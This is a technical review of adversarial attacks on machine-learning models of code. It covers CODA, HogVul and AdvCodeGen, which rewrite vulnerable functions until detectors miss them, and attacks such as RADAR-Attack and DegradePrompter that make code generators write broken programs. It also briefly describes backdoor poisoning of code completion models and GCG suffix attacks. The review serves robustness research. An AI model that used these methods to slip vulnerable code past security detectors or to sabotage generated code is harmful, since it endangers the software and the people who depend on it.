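CODA, from *Code Difference Guided Adversarial Example Generation for Deep Code Models*, reduces the number of model runs by choosing its changes before testing them on the target model. It finds the model's second most likely label for the input program, then collects training programs with that label. It samples 256 of these at random and keeps the 64 most similar to the input program when all names are hidden. CODA then makes the input program look more like those 64 without changing its behavior.

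CODA changes the structure first, using 20 rules such as turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop or `i++` into `i = i + 1`. The probability of each change depends on how common the two forms are in the similar programs. If those programs contain 30 `while` loops and 10 `for` loops, CODA converts each `for` loop in the target with probability 0.75. Then it renames variables using names from the similar programs, starting with those closest in meaning to the originals, and runs the model after each renaming.

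In one case, CodeBERT labelled a sorting function "sort" with 96.5% confidence, and its second most likely label was "palindrome". A palindrome checker in the training data used `while` loops and variables named `t` and `len`. After CODA changed the sorting function to use `while` loops and the same two variable names, CodeBERT labelled it "palindrome" with 90.9% confidence.

On the three tasks in the table above, CODA's attacks on CodeBERT succeeded on 89.6%, 44.7% and 79.1% of examples, and CODA ran the model 79% less often than ALERT did. Its average success rate against CodeBERT over five tasks was 73.0%. This fell to 62.7% without the structural changes, 35.1% without renaming, and 30.8% when CODA used random training programs instead of similar ones with the label the model ranked second most likely. So its success depends mostly on choosing the right programs to imitate and borrowing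 their names. Four raters scored the naturalness of both CODA's and ALERT's changes at around 4.5 out of 5, and CARROT's at 2.9.

Nguyen and colleagues' own attack, GraphCodeAttack, inserts dead code without changing the existing code. It runs the target model on sample programs and looks for syntax tree fragments that often appear with one prediction and rarely with another. A second language model fills in the fragments' missing names and operators, and the attack puts the result where it can never run, for example behind the condition `false && (...)`. Against CodeBERT, with a limit of 2,000 steps and 100 seconds per program, it succeeded on 77% of examples in vulnerability detection and 61% in authorship attribution. Against GraphCodeBERT, it succeeded on 84% in authorship attribution but only 5% in clone detection, where ALERT and CARROT both did better.

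Those insertions are easy to notice. In the vulnerability task, they lengthened the functions that CodeBERT read by an average of 57%. A filter that deletes branches with a constant false condition would also remove many of them.

### Attacks from 2026

*HogVul* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) combined renaming and restructuring in one search to attack vulnerability detectors. It uses particle swarm optimisation, where each "particle" is a set of renamings for the same function. At every iteration, a particle partly continues in its previous direction and partly moves toward the best set it has found and the best set any particle has found. If the detector's confidence stops falling, HogVul starts making structural changes to the best program so far, such as replacing `while (1)` with `for (;;)`, and it can later switch back to renaming. Its success rates ranged from 75% to 97% across three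 datasets and three models (CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5), on average about 26 percentage points above those of ALERT and a dead-code attack.

In *AdvCodeGen* (Jung, Li and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes the variants. The attack parses a vulnerable C or C++ function, picks an applicable rule from a set of 19 rewriting rules, and asks GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to apply it without changing the function's behaviour. If the result parses but the vulnerability detector still flags the function, the attack tries again, with up to four rewrites in sequence. It needs only the detector's label, not its confidence.

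Jung and colleagues attacked six detectors, including StarCoder2 and CodeGen2.5, two code generation models fine-tuned as classifiers. The attack's success rate averaged 51% and was highest, at 81.5%, against StarCoder2 on BigVul, a dataset of functions linked to publicly reported vulnerabilities. Four earlier attacks, including ALERT, CARROT and CODA, averaged between 11% and 17%. Without the rules, GPT-4o-mini succeeded 34% of the time when asked only to transform the code, and 30% when also told to evade a detector.

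The main exception was GraphCodeBERT on BigVul, where AdvCodeGen succeeded 14% of the time and ALERT 52%. Jung and colleagues suggest that GraphCodeBERT's data-flow graph protects it against structural changes but makes it more sensitive to names. However, GraphCodeBERT detected only 45% of the vulnerable functions before any attack, while CodeBERT detected 89%, so the two models may differ in more than robustness.

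### Comparing the attacks

The attacks differ in what the attacker must have. All of them require running the target model many times.

| Attack | What it uses from the target | What else it needs | Changes it makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MHM | Probabilities | A list of names | Renaming |
| ALERT | Probabilities | The pre-trained model behind the target | Renaming |
| CARROT | Gradients and outputs | Dead-code templates | Renaming, dead code |
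| CODA | Probabilities | Labelled training examples | Restructuring, renaming |
| GraphCodeAttack | Probabilities | Sample programs, a second language model | Dead code |
| HogVul | Probabilities | A list of names | Renaming, restructuring |
| AdvCodeGen | Labels | GPT-4o-mini | 19 rules, including renaming |

Papers often call ALERT and CODA black-box attacks, but someone attacking a commercial service may see only a label, and may not have the training data or know which pre-trained model the company started from.

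Success rates from different papers aren't comparable, even for the same attack. ALERT's success rate against CodeBERT on Devign, the dataset behind its vulnerability results above, was 54% in its own paper, 78% in tests by Yang and colleagues, and 22% in tests by Jung and colleagues. Each group fine-tuned its own copy of CodeBERT. Jung and colleagues also removed near-duplicates from the test set, attacked only vulnerable functions, and allowed at most 5 substitutes per token instead of ALERT's 30. These differences in set-up changed the success rate by more than most claimed improvements of one attack over another.

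Several of these papers also retrained the models on adversarial examples. After retraining, CodeBERT classified 88% of ALERT's examples correctly and GraphCodeBERT 92%, where the original models had failed on all of them. These figures probably overstate the protection, because ALERT had found the examples by attacking the original models, and a real attacker would search again against the retrained model. The retrained CodeBERT classified only 68% of the restricted MHM's examples correctly, even though that attack used the same candidate names as ALERT. Jung and colleagues report accuracies of 81% to 98% after retraining, measured on about 43 test examples per model.

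### Do the changed programs still do the same thing?

An attack counts as successful only if the changed program behaves like the original. Zhang and colleagues tried an attack designed for English text on their LSTM. The attack changed the model's prediction for 92.5% of programs, but only 11.1% of the changed programs were valid, so the true success rate was 10.3%.

Attacks made for code avoid most such failures by using rules. ALERT renames only local variables defined in the snippet, and never to a name that already appears there. GraphCodeAttack and AdvCodeGen rely on language models, which can make mistakes, so both check the output with the parser Tree-sitter. A parser catches a missing bracket but not an undeclared variable or a wrong result. Yang and colleagues say that HogVul keeps programs working, but their main results measure only how similar the new code is to the old, not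 whether it compiles or passes tests.

The functions Jung and colleagues attacked have no tests. They therefore applied their rewrites to 160 C++ solutions and ran the tests on those. The solutions came from HumanEval-X, a version of HumanEval in several programming languages.

| Rewrites in sequence | Compile | Pass the unit tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160 | 160 |
| 2 | 157 | 147 |
| 3 | 152 | 145 |
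| 4 | 153 | 149 |

They summarise this as 97.19% compiling and 91.88% passing the tests. The first figure is the average over all four rows. The second matches both the second row and the average of the last three, but the average over all four would be 93.9%. If each rewrite started from the previous result, the rise from 145 to 149 is also odd, because a rewrite that preserves behaviour can't repair a broken program.

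After four rewrites, about 7% of the programs failed their tests. If the same share of the attacked functions broke, and all of those were counted as successful attacks, excluding them would lower the average success rate from 51% to about 44%, still far above the rates of the earlier attacks in the same experiment. But the attacked functions come from large C and C++ projects and depend on code elsewhere, so GPT-4o-mini may have broken them more often than short, self-contained exercises.

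Some of the rules are also unsafe as printed. One turns `if (C1) A1; else A2;` into a `switch` on C1 that runs A1 in case 1 and A2 otherwise. In C, any nonzero condition counts as true, so if C1 is 5, the original runs A1 and the new version runs A2. Another rule adds an empty `case 0` before `case 1` without a `break`, so when the value is 0, execution now falls through to code it used to skip. GPT-4o-mini may have applied the rules more carefully than they are written, as the perfect first row of the table suggests, but Jung and colleagues found by hand that some renamings and type changes had altered a program's meaning.

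Code rewritten to attack a vulnerability detector must keep its vulnerability as well as pass ordinary tests. One of the 19 rules replaces `x + y > z` with a version that multiplies x and z by 2.0 and then by 0.5. If the variables are integers, this moves the calculation into floating point, where x + y no longer overflows as an integer. If that overflow was the vulnerability, the rewrite has fixed it. A detector that now calls the function safe is right, but the experiment would count its answer as a successful attack.

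## Why have generators been studied less than classifiers?

Nearly every attack described so far targets a model that picks a label or a name. AdvCodeGen attacked StarCoder2 and CodeGen2.5 only as vulnerability detectors, though both can write programs. Two surveys from 2024 show the same imbalance across the field.

### Counting the attacks by task

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Security of Language Models for Code*, searched for papers from 2018 to August 2024 and found 40 that propose adversarial attacks on models of code. The table counts the papers for each task, based on their list of each paper's tasks. Some papers attack models for several tasks and count in more than one row.

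| What the attacked model does | 2018–2022 | 2023–August 2024 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks a label, name or match | 17 | 15 | 32 |
| Summarises code in words | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Translates or repairs code | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Writes code from a description | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| All papers | 20 | 20 | 40 |

One of the four attacks on generators, DeceptPrompt, looks for prompts that make a model write working code with a security vulnerability. Only the other three try to make the program incorrect: a 2021 attack by Anand and colleagues, a 2023 attack on GPT-2, and RADAR-Attack (2024), which changes the function's name in the prompt. Models that translate or repair code also write programs, and counting attacks on them brings the total to seven.

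*A Survey on Adversarial Machine Learning for Code Data* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) covers 22 papers on adversarial attacks up to September 2024. It doesn't list their tasks, but 16 of them also appear in the other survey, which puts none of them under code generation. The titles of the remaining six don't mention code generation either. Because the two surveys overlap so much, this one adds little independent evidence.

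These counts leave out a lot of work on generators. Chen, Sun and colleagues included only papers that propose an attack or a defence, so ReCode, a benchmark, isn't among their 40 attacks. The surveys also don't give the total number of papers on each task. The count for generation may be low partly because few people worked on code generators before 2021.

The survey by Chen and colleagues also covers 16 papers on backdoor attacks, which tamper with a model's training so that a trigger in the input produces an output the attacker has chosen. Six of the 16 (38%) target generators, including models that complete code or turn questions into database queries, compared with 10% of the adversarial attacks.

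A likely reason is that a backdoor attacker knows which output to look for, while an attacker who wants any wrong program has to recognise one first. In 2021, Schuster and colleagues poisoned two code completion models so that they would suggest a chosen "bait". They could measure success by the models' confidence in the bait, which rose from 0–20% to 30–100%.

### Recognising a wrong program

A changed label is enough to show that a classifier has failed. For a model M that generates text or code, Paul, Zhu and Bayley (2026), in *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation*, offer this as a possible definition of failure, where t is the original input and x the changed one:

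$$\lVert M(t), M(x) \rVert \ge \delta$$

The left side measures how much the two outputs differ, and δ is a threshold. Someone has to choose both the measure and the threshold, and will misjudge many programs if they choose poorly. Suppose the task is to return the largest number in a list. The expressions `max(xs)` and `sorted(xs)[-1]` look quite different but are both right, while `min(xs)` differs from the first by only two letters and is wrong. Running all three on the list [1, 2] distinguishes the right expressions from the wrong one, since they return 2, 2 and 1.

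English text is hard to score because, unlike code, it can't be run. Suppose a model is summarising code and the reference summary is "returns the largest item in the list". The summary "returns the smallest item in the list" shares six of its seven words with the reference but is false, while "finds the maximum" shares only one and is true. ReCode (Wang and colleagues) argued that the difficulty of scoring text had held back robustness research on generation, and that running the generated code gives an objective score.

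That score requires tests, and HumanEval and MBPP only appeared in 2021. Some researchers still compared text after that. According to Paul and colleagues, a 2022 study by Liguori and colleagues scored a model's translations from English into assembly code by their resemblance to a reference solution and by manual checks, without running tests. RADAR-Attack guided its search with CodeBLEU, which compares syntax and data flow as well as text.

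For their experiments, Paul and colleagues used EvoSuite, which automatically writes tests for Java programs. The generated program must pass tests made from the reference solution, and the reference must pass tests made from the generated program. The second condition is meant to catch extra behavior in the generated program that tests made from the reference may never trigger. The method still needs a correct reference solution for every task.

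The difficulty of scoring can't be the whole explanation. Summaries are harder to score than programs, yet six of the surveyed attacks target summarisation and only four target generation. Researchers evidently accepted imperfect scores when they wanted to study a task. Only three attacks target code translation, even though its input and output are both code, so an attacker can rewrite the input by exact rules and tests can check the output.

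Attacks such as ALERT also use the classifier's confidence to guide their search, whereas a test suite for generated code mostly shows only whether the code passes or fails. The number of tests passed is a rough substitute for confidence, but it often stays the same until the program breaks.

### Cost and noise

Search-based attacks run the target model hundreds of times, and a generator is much slower to run than a classifier. A classifier such as CodeBERT processes its whole input in one pass, while a generator needs a pass for every token it writes, so a 200-token function takes about 200 passes. CARROT and MHM both took about 0.013 seconds per run of the models they attacked. BASFuzz, a search-based method of testing language models on ordinary text cited by Paul and colleagues, needs 148 to 286 queries and 284 to 553 seconds to find one adversarial example, or roughly one to four seconds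 per query. The gap is around a hundredfold, though the comparison is rough because the models and hardware differ.

Running the tests takes further computation, but for short functions it was already practical in 2021. To estimate pass@100 on HumanEval, the developers of Codex had to generate at least 100 programs for each of the 164 problems, or at least 16,400 in all, and test every one. A search that tried 100 prompts per problem would also need 16,400 test runs. The computation required better explains the lack of searches on whole repositories, where a coding agent takes many steps to produce a single patch.

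Random sampling causes a different problem, because chance failures add up over a long search. If a model passes 99% of the time whatever the wording, a search that tries 200 versions of a prompt once each will still find at least one failure 87% of the time. A typical classifier always gives the same answer to the same input, so it doesn't have this problem.

*A Tertiary Review of Large Language Model-Based Code Generating Tasks* (Chochlov, English and Buckley, 2026) cites a review which found that temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are, strongly affects the stability of its output. But researchers can remove most of this noise, as Wang and colleagues did, or average it out over repeated runs. Noise makes careful experiments more work, but it probably didn't stop many people from attacking generators.

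### Prompts in natural language

Studies that reword prompts often take more work because they need human raters. For instance, Anand and colleagues had people judge whether the reworded task descriptions were grammatical and natural.

But the same problem did not hold back research on text classifiers, which HotFlip and many later attacks targeted. A generator's prompt also usually contains some code, so an attacker can often change the code and leave the English alone, as RADAR-Attack does.

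### Late arrival and missing gradients

The dates in the table support the simpler explanation that good code generators arrived late. Up to 2022, only one of the 20 attack papers targeted a model that writes code. From 2023 to August 2024, six of 20 did, counting translation and repair.

Weak generators are also poor targets, because an adversarial example has to start from a task that the model solves. Codex solved only about 47 of the HumanEval problems at the first attempt. A classifier that correctly labels most of a test set of thousands gives an attacker far more starting points.

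Codex was also available only as a remote service, so outsiders could not compute its gradients. This ruled out white-box attacks on it, but doesn't explain why black-box attacks on generators were rare too. Chen and colleagues classify 33 of their 40 attacks as black-box, although one of the 33, CARROT, uses gradients. Most researchers who attacked classifiers therefore already worked without gradients, even against models whose weights are public, such as CodeBERT.

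Open generators have existed since at least 2022, when Wang and colleagues tested CodeGen. Researchers could have attacked them with gradients but mostly didn't. One reason, according to *On the Adversarial Robustness of Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models for Code* (2024), is that white-box attacks take a lot of computation and are often impractical. Paul and colleagues likewise suspect that such an attack could require a great deal of computation on a large model.

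Gradients from a different model may also be enough. DAMP's examples did not noticeably carry over between models, but the survey by Yang and colleagues cites a 2023 experiment in which adversarial examples made with a small model's gradients also worked against large language models.

The late arrival of capable generators fits the counts best of these explanations. The lack of tests probably mattered most before 2021, and the cost of running large models matters more now, especially for coding agents. Nobody has measured how much each factor contributed.

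### Does the gap still exist?

Generators are no longer neglected in tests that use random or fixed changes. Besides ReCode and the benchmarks that followed it, Paul and colleagues list studies that replaced words with synonyms in prompts for Codex, paraphrased prompts for GitHub Copilot, and compared ordinary models with quantized ones, which store their weights at lower precision. Chochlov and colleagues also found that 16 of 30 literature reviews on code-generating tasks discuss robustness, compared with 18 that discuss accuracy. However, many of those reviews use "robustness" for other problems, such as test data leaking into the training set, so this isn't a count of perturbation studies.

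Attacks that search for a harmful change remain less common, although the survey counts stop in 2024, so the current ratio is unknown. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models for Code* introduced one such attack, DegradePrompter, after the surveys' cut-off dates. It uses a second language model to write a suffix meant to make the target produce broken or incorrect code, and needs neither gradients nor probabilities from the target. Adding a suffix is a different kind of change from rewording the prompt, and the added text could alter the task.

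White-box attacks on code generators are the rarest. In November 2026, Paul and colleagues could name only one white-box study of a code generator, the 2023 attack on GPT-2 by Zhu and Zhang, and they hedged this with "perhaps". Their review leaves out ReCode, RADAR-Attack and DeceptPrompt, so it isn't exhaustive.

At least one later paper, *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025), does use gradients on coding prompts. It applied GCG, which uses them to choose a suffix for a prompt, to open models and found coding prompts easier to attack than prompts from a safety benchmark. But it judged success by how the response began or by asking GPT-4o, so its success rates don't measure how often a harmless rewording makes a model write a program that fails its tests.

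Another apparent counterexample is probably a mistake by Yang and colleagues, who say that Improta and colleagues used gradient-based examples to train a generator of security exploits. Yang and colleagues also call MHM gradient-based, though it uses no gradients, and Paul and colleagues describe Improta's changes as replacing words with synonyms and leaving words out. Without that case, the attack on GPT-2 is the only one in these studies that uses a generator's own gradients to reword a task description.

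## How is an attack aimed at a model that writes code?

Many changes to a generated program are harmless, so an attacker has to choose what to aim for. Published attacks try to raise the model's loss on a reference solution, lower the similarity between the model's output and the reference, or make the output fail its tests.

### Loss, similarity and tests

Suppose the reference solution y consists of the tokens y₁ to yₙ. Given a changed prompt x′, the model's loss on it is

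$$J(x', y) = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P(y_t \mid x', y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

To compute this, the attacker gives the model the prompt followed by the reference and records the probability of each token. One pass is enough because the model doesn't have to write anything. The result also has a gradient.

An attack on similarity has the model write a program G(x′) for each altered prompt x′ and searches for the prompt that minimises a score such as CodeBLEU(y, G(x′)). This requires a reference program y but no tests or gradients. An attack on tests searches for an altered prompt x′ for which G(x′) fails the tests, although the program G(x) from the original prompt x passes them.

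The first two goals can mistake a correct program for a failure. Suppose the task is to say whether n is even, and the model chooses among three programs with these made-up probabilities:

| Program | Correct? | Original prompt | Reworded prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| `return n % 2 == 0` (reference) | Yes | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| `return not n % 2` | Yes | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| `return n % 2 == 1` | No | 0.05 | 0.05 |

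Rewording the prompt raises the model's loss on the reference program from 0.11 to 1.61, but the model still writes a correct program 95% of the time. The program it is now most likely to write resembles the reference less than the wrong program does, because the wrong program differs from the reference by only one character. An attacker who relied on loss or similarity would count this rewording as a success.

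A model can also start to fail with little change in its loss. For example, if the reference program's probability falls from 0.50 to 0.45 while a wrong program's rises from 0.40 to 0.55, the loss rises only from 0.69 to 0.80. But a model that always gives its most likely answer will now output the wrong program.

### Rewritten descriptions on AlgoLisp

The earliest of these attacks already used tests. In *On Adversarial Robustness of Synthetic Code Generation*, Anand, Kayal and Singh (2021) used AlgoLisp, a set of 100,000 machine-generated problems, each with an English description, a solution in a small Lisp-like language and 10 tests. They attacked two Transformers of their own and SketchAdapt, in which a neural network drafts an outline and a symbolic search fills in the gaps.

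The attack needs no access to the model and involves no search. Anand and colleagues applied five kinds of rewriting to test problems, producing about 1,000 rewritten descriptions, and counted an error if the model's program failed any test. The table gives error rates for SketchAdapt and the simpler of the two Transformers; the other Transformer did about as well.

| Change to the description | SketchAdapt | Transformer |
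|---|---|---|
| None (whole test set) | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| Remove redundant words | 4.7% | 3.7% |
| Replace a word with a synonym | 5.7% | 8.1% |
| Change the voice of the sentence | 70.2% | 24.9% |
| Rename variables | 48.0% | 42.5% |
| Swap variable names | 70.0% | 67.7% |

Removing words had no detectable effect with about 200 descriptions of each kind. "Changing the voice" was meant to turn active sentences into passive ones, but the example in the paper only moves a clause. "Given a number a, your task is to compute a factorial" became "Your task is to compute a factorial, given a number a", and the model then wrote a program that filters a list.

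The last two changes also alter the correct program. If the description calls the string `b` instead of `a`, the correct answer changes from `(strlen a)` to `(strlen b)`, but the model still wrote `(strlen a)`. This is a real failure, but it differs from the failures on rearranged sentences, where the model changed a correct answer.

Anand and colleagues blame the training data, which has a vocabulary of under 300 words and nearly always introduces variables in alphabetical order. The results of their remedy partly support this explanation. After they added about 63,000 varied descriptions to the training set, SketchAdapt's error rate fell from 70% to 20% on rearranged sentences. It stayed at 68% on swapped variables, but the new descriptions were not designed to vary variable order.

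### CodeAttack

Jha and Reddy (2023), in *CodeAttack*, attacked models that translate, repair or summarise code. Their attack needs the model's output scores but not its gradients. It works as follows:

1. Hide each input token in turn and add up how far the model's scores for its original output tokens fall. Rank the input tokens by this total.
2. Take the most influential token and ask CodeBERT for its 50 best replacements.
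3. Discard any replacement of a different class (a keyword for an identifier, say) and any that adds or removes more than one operator. Brackets and semicolons count as operators.
4. Try the remaining replacements. Stop as soon as the quality of the output has dropped by a set amount. Otherwise keep a replacement and move on to the next token.

The attack may change up to 40% of the tokens, and the cosine similarity between the original and changed code must stay above 0.5. CodeBLEU measures the quality of translation and repair. The results below are for translation from C# to Java and repair of Java functions.

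| Task | Model | CodeBLEU before | After | Success rate | Model runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | CodeT5 | 74.0 | 61.7 | 89% | 37 |
| Translation | CodeBERT | 71.2 | 54.1 | 98% | 26 |
| Translation | GraphCodeBERT | 66.8 | 38.8 | 98% | 21 |
| Repair | CodeT5 | 61.1 | 53.2 | 99% | 31 |
| Repair | CodeBERT | 61.3 | 52.0 | 99% | 26 |
| Repair | GraphCodeBERT | 62.2 | 52.0 | 99% | 25 |

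The attack changed fewer than three tokens on average. Attacking PHP summarisation took more model runs, between 183 and 315, and cut the summaries' BLEU scores by almost half, from about 20 to 11. Two attacks designed for English text had lower success rates in every case.

In the repair task, a success rate of 99% goes with an average fall of only 8 to 10 points in CodeBLEU. An attack counts as a success if it moves the output away from the reference, possibly by a few tokens, even if a repair that used to work still works.

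CodeAttack also often breaks the input. Three annotators checked a sample of changed snippets and found correct syntax in 70% of those in C#, 60% in Java and 76% in Python. In one example, the attack changed the parameter `byte b` to `bytes b`, but C# has no built-in `bytes` type. Deleting a minus sign would leave the code valid but change what it computes, and a model that translated the new code faithfully would lose points. Jha and Reddy deliberately target the names and comments that people read, which they call the natural channel of code, and their raters found the changed code easy to understand (4.14 out of 5). But understandable code need not behave like the original, so these figures are weak evidence of robustness to meaning-preserving changes.

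### Renaming functions and deleting subtrees

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Enhancing the Robustness of Code Pre-trained Models*, tried two simpler attacks on similar tasks. One replaces the function's name with a random word. The other parses the code into a syntax tree and deletes a random node and everything below it. Neither attack involves a search or uses the model's output, so neither has a stopping rule.

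The table shows average scores for translation between Java and C#. An exact match is a translation identical to the reference.

| Model | BLEU, original | Renamed | Subtree deleted | Exact match, original | Renamed | Subtree deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCodeBERT | 76.6 | 73.5 | 42.5 | 59.1% | 57.5% | 26.3% |
| PLBART | 80.7 | 60.1 | 10.5 | 64.8% | 34.2% | 6.9% |
| CodeT5 | 82.0 | 78.1 | 47.7 | 66.5% | 61.8% | 31.9% |
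| UniXcoder | 76.6 | 72.3 | 37.6 | 63.5% | 60.8% | 25.9% |

Deleting a subtree isn't a meaning-preserving change. In the paper's illustration, it removes the condition from `x = b if b > a else a`, which leaves invalid Python. A model could translate the missing part correctly only by guessing it, so the large drops are expected.

Renaming does preserve meaning, but the small drops for three of the models are hard to interpret. If the reference kept the old name, a model that copied the new name into its translation could never match the reference exactly, yet CodeT5 still matched 62% of the time. The renaming may have rarely taken effect on Java code. When the models summarised code, renaming lowered CodeT5's BLEU score from 20.0 to 15.8 on Python and from 26.0 to 15.4 on PHP, but on Java CodeT5 stayed at 20.3 and GraphCodeBERT at 18.72. PLBART's large drop in translation doesn't fit this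 explanation well.

### Searching for a worse function name

*How Important are Good Method Names in Neural Code Generation?* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) introduces RADAR-Attack, which targets models that write a function from a description and a signature. The attack changes only the function's name. It splits a name such as `decode_dict_to_str` into words and lists variants of each word, including typing errors, lookalike characters ("1" for "l") and the five words with the most similar embeddings. A genetic algorithm searches for the combination that gives the lowest CodeBLEU, stopping early if several generations bring no improvement.

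Yang and colleagues chose CodeBLEU as the search objective because most datasets have no tests, and kept it for HumanEval, which has them. But they also ran HumanEval's tests on the results. For three models (Replit, CodeGen and CodeT5+), pass@1 fell by between 32% and 44% of its original value. So the search did find names that broke the generated programs, although a search guided by the tests might have found more.

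The drops are harder to compare with others for two reasons. Yang and colleagues removed the worked examples from HumanEval's descriptions because the examples contain the function's name, but this also removed a clue to the task. Also, word embeddings often place opposites such as "max" and "min" close together, so some of the new names may have contradicted the description.

### Zhu and Zhang's attack on GPT-2

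In *How Robust Is a Large Pre-trained Language Model for Code Generation?* (2023), Zhu and Zhang used gradients to attack GPT-2, a general-purpose language model from 2019. The problems came from APPS, a collection of programming exercises and contest problems. Their method, M-CGA, runs for several iterations and keeps the variant with the greatest effect. According to the survey by Chen and colleagues, M-CGA succeeded 65% of the time with very small changes. Zhu and Zhang also measured the tree edit distance between the old and new outputs, which is roughly the number of edits needed to turn one program's syntax tree into the other's. Like CodeBLEU, this measures how much a program has changed but not whether it still works.

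The 65% can't be compared directly with a drop in pass@1, because it isn't clear which programs counted as working. Chen and colleagues write only that Zhu and Zhang checked whether GPT-2 could generate "correct or standard-compliant code". These requirements differ, because a program can follow every coding standard and still give wrong answers. If breaking a standard was enough for the attack to succeed, some of the 65% may be programs that still solved the problem. Even a criterion based on tests could be strict or lenient. If passing a single test were enough, a program that passed one test out of ten would count as working, but under pass@1 it would count as a failure.

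### Instruction-tuned models

DegradePrompter, the attack from *On the Adversarial Robustness of Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models for Code*, targets models fine-tuned to follow instructions. GPT-4 Turbo adds one to three lines of Python after a coding problem, such as unused variables, needless conditions or misleading comments. It writes them in a single attempt, without access to the target model's answers, so the attack has no search or stopping rule. The new prompt's embedding must stay within a cosine distance of 0.1 of the original's on HumanEval, or 0.2 on MBPP.

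For comparison, the study also added lines picked at random from a short handwritten list, such as `flag = 0` or `result = []`. The table gives pass@1, estimated from 10 programs per problem.

| Model | HumanEval, original | Handwritten lines | GPT-4 Turbo's lines | MBPP, original | Handwritten lines | GPT-4 Turbo's lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-Instruct 7B | 40.1% | 29.8% | 29.9% | 51.1% | 44.9% | 38.2% |
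| OctoCoder 15B | 38.0% | 17.8% | 25.8% | 54.8% | 44.6% | 42.5% |
| WizardCoder 15B | 55.3% | 37.6% | 36.3% | 61.6% | 48.3% | 46.4% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-Instruct 6.7B | 72.6% | 70.6% | 61.2% | 73.6% | 72.1% | 63.2% |
| Phind 34B | 73.4% | 70.2% | 60.7% | 74.1% | 67.2% | 60.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 74.8% | 65.4% | 56.2% | 79.2% | 78.7% | 64.7% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 82.3% | 82.9% | 62.6% | 78.7% | 74.7% | 61.7% |
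| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.5% | 90.2% | 87.0% | 85.7% | 74.9% |

Almost any extra code lowered the weaker models' scores. OctoCoder lost more than half its HumanEval score to the handwritten lines, which were not tailored to the problem. The handwritten lines mostly had little effect on the stronger models, and only the tailored ones lowered their scores much. Even the tailored lines had little effect on GPT-4o on HumanEval, but they lowered its MBPP score by 12 points. MBPP's descriptions are shorter and vaguer, which may let a misleading comment influence the answer more.

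Some of these prompts may not describe the same task as the originals. Adding an unused variable changes nothing, but the instructions to GPT-4 Turbo also suggest comments that point to a wrong way of solving the problem, and a model that uses such a comment is following part of its prompt. The distance limit doesn't rule this out, because a short comment barely changes the embedding of a long description. The average distance was only about 0.04. The drops therefore partly measure how well a model ignores misleading comments, which is useful to know but differs from robustness to rewording. All these models date from 2024 or earlier.

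### Could DAMP attack a generator?

DAMP's central step works unchanged on a code generator. The attacker represents a name in the prompt as a one-hot vector, computes the loss J on a reference solution, and takes the gradient with respect to that vector. The hard parts are choosing the loss and checking the result.

Renaming a variable in the prompt can change the correct output, a difficulty that doesn't arise with classifiers. Suppose the prompt asks for the largest element of a list, the parameter is `xs`, and the reference is `return max(xs)`. If the attacker renames the parameter to `items`, the correct answer becomes `return max(items)`. Almost any new name would sharply raise the loss on the old reference, because a model that works correctly would stop writing `xs`. The attacker therefore has to rename the variable in the reference too, and include those occurrences when computing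 the gradient. Renaming the function causes the same problem if the solution is recursive.

Even then, a higher loss may only mean that the model is now more likely to write another correct solution. In a targeted attack, the attacker avoids this problem by choosing a specific wrong program, such as `return min(items)`, and lowering the loss on it. This goal is harder to reach because it excludes many other failures that the attacker would also accept. In both cases, the attacker must still generate a program from each new prompt and run the tests, since the tests have no gradient.

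For a model with N parameters, a DAMP search of width 2 and depth 2 takes up to about 12,000N arithmetic operations, assuming a 300-token prompt and a 200-token solution. Running the model takes about 2N operations per token, so one forward pass over the prompt and solution takes about 1,000N. The backward pass takes about as many again, because DAMP doesn't need gradients for the weights. Generating a 200-token program from the changed prompt also takes about 1,000N. The search computes up to three gradients, at about 2,000N each, and checks up to six names, at about 1,000N each.

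For a model with 7 billion parameters, that comes to 8.4 × 10¹³ operations per problem, or 1.4 × 10¹⁶ for all of HumanEval. A processor that sustains 10¹⁴ operations per second would finish the benchmark in a little over two minutes. The real time would be longer because generating text one token at a time uses the hardware inefficiently. Trying all 50,000 subwords in one position would take about 4,000 times as much arithmetic.

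Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Transfer Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models on Coding Tasks*, say that optimising attacks directly on large models takes a great deal of computation in practice. This seems too pessimistic for a search as small as DAMP's, on short functions and an open model of moderate size. The computation needed rises quickly with longer searches, larger models, or repeated sampling to average out noise.

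It's unclear whether anyone has run DAMP on a code generator. Jha and Reddy cite it but compare CodeAttack only with the two attacks designed for English. Yang and colleagues also cite it but use a search without gradients.

A close relative is a 2021 attack by Srikant and colleagues on a seq2seq model, which reads a Python function and predicts its name. DAMP changes one variable, while this attack decides which places to change as well as what to put there. Write the program as a matrix P with a one-hot row for each token. A vector z marks the chosen places with ones, and a matrix u holds the one-hot vectors of the new tokens. The attack then solves

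$$\min_{z,\,u}\ \ell_{\text{attack}}\big((1-z)\cdot P + z\cdot u\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i z_i \le k$$

Here ℓ_attack is a loss that falls as the model does worse, and k is the largest number of places the attacker may change. The changes include new names, print statements and dead code. Srikant and colleagues also smoothed the loss by averaging it over random nearby inputs, which made the gradients more useful and raised the attack's success rate.

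### Transfer between models

An attacker could avoid most of this work if adversarial examples carried over from small models to large ones. Zhang and colleagues tested this by running the attack by Srikant and colleagues on a seq2seq model with 48 million parameters, changing up to five places per function. They then gave the same functions to much larger models, which had to choose each function's name from a list of 500. The table gives each model's accuracy on 1,000 original functions and the share of its correct answers that became wrong after the attack.

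| Model | Accuracy on originals | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| seq2seq (attacked directly) | 100% | 44.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 60.7% | 29.5% |
| GPT-4 | 67.0% | 21.0% |
| Claude Instant 1 | 47.4% | 25.1% |
| Claude 2 | 59.6% | 23.0% |
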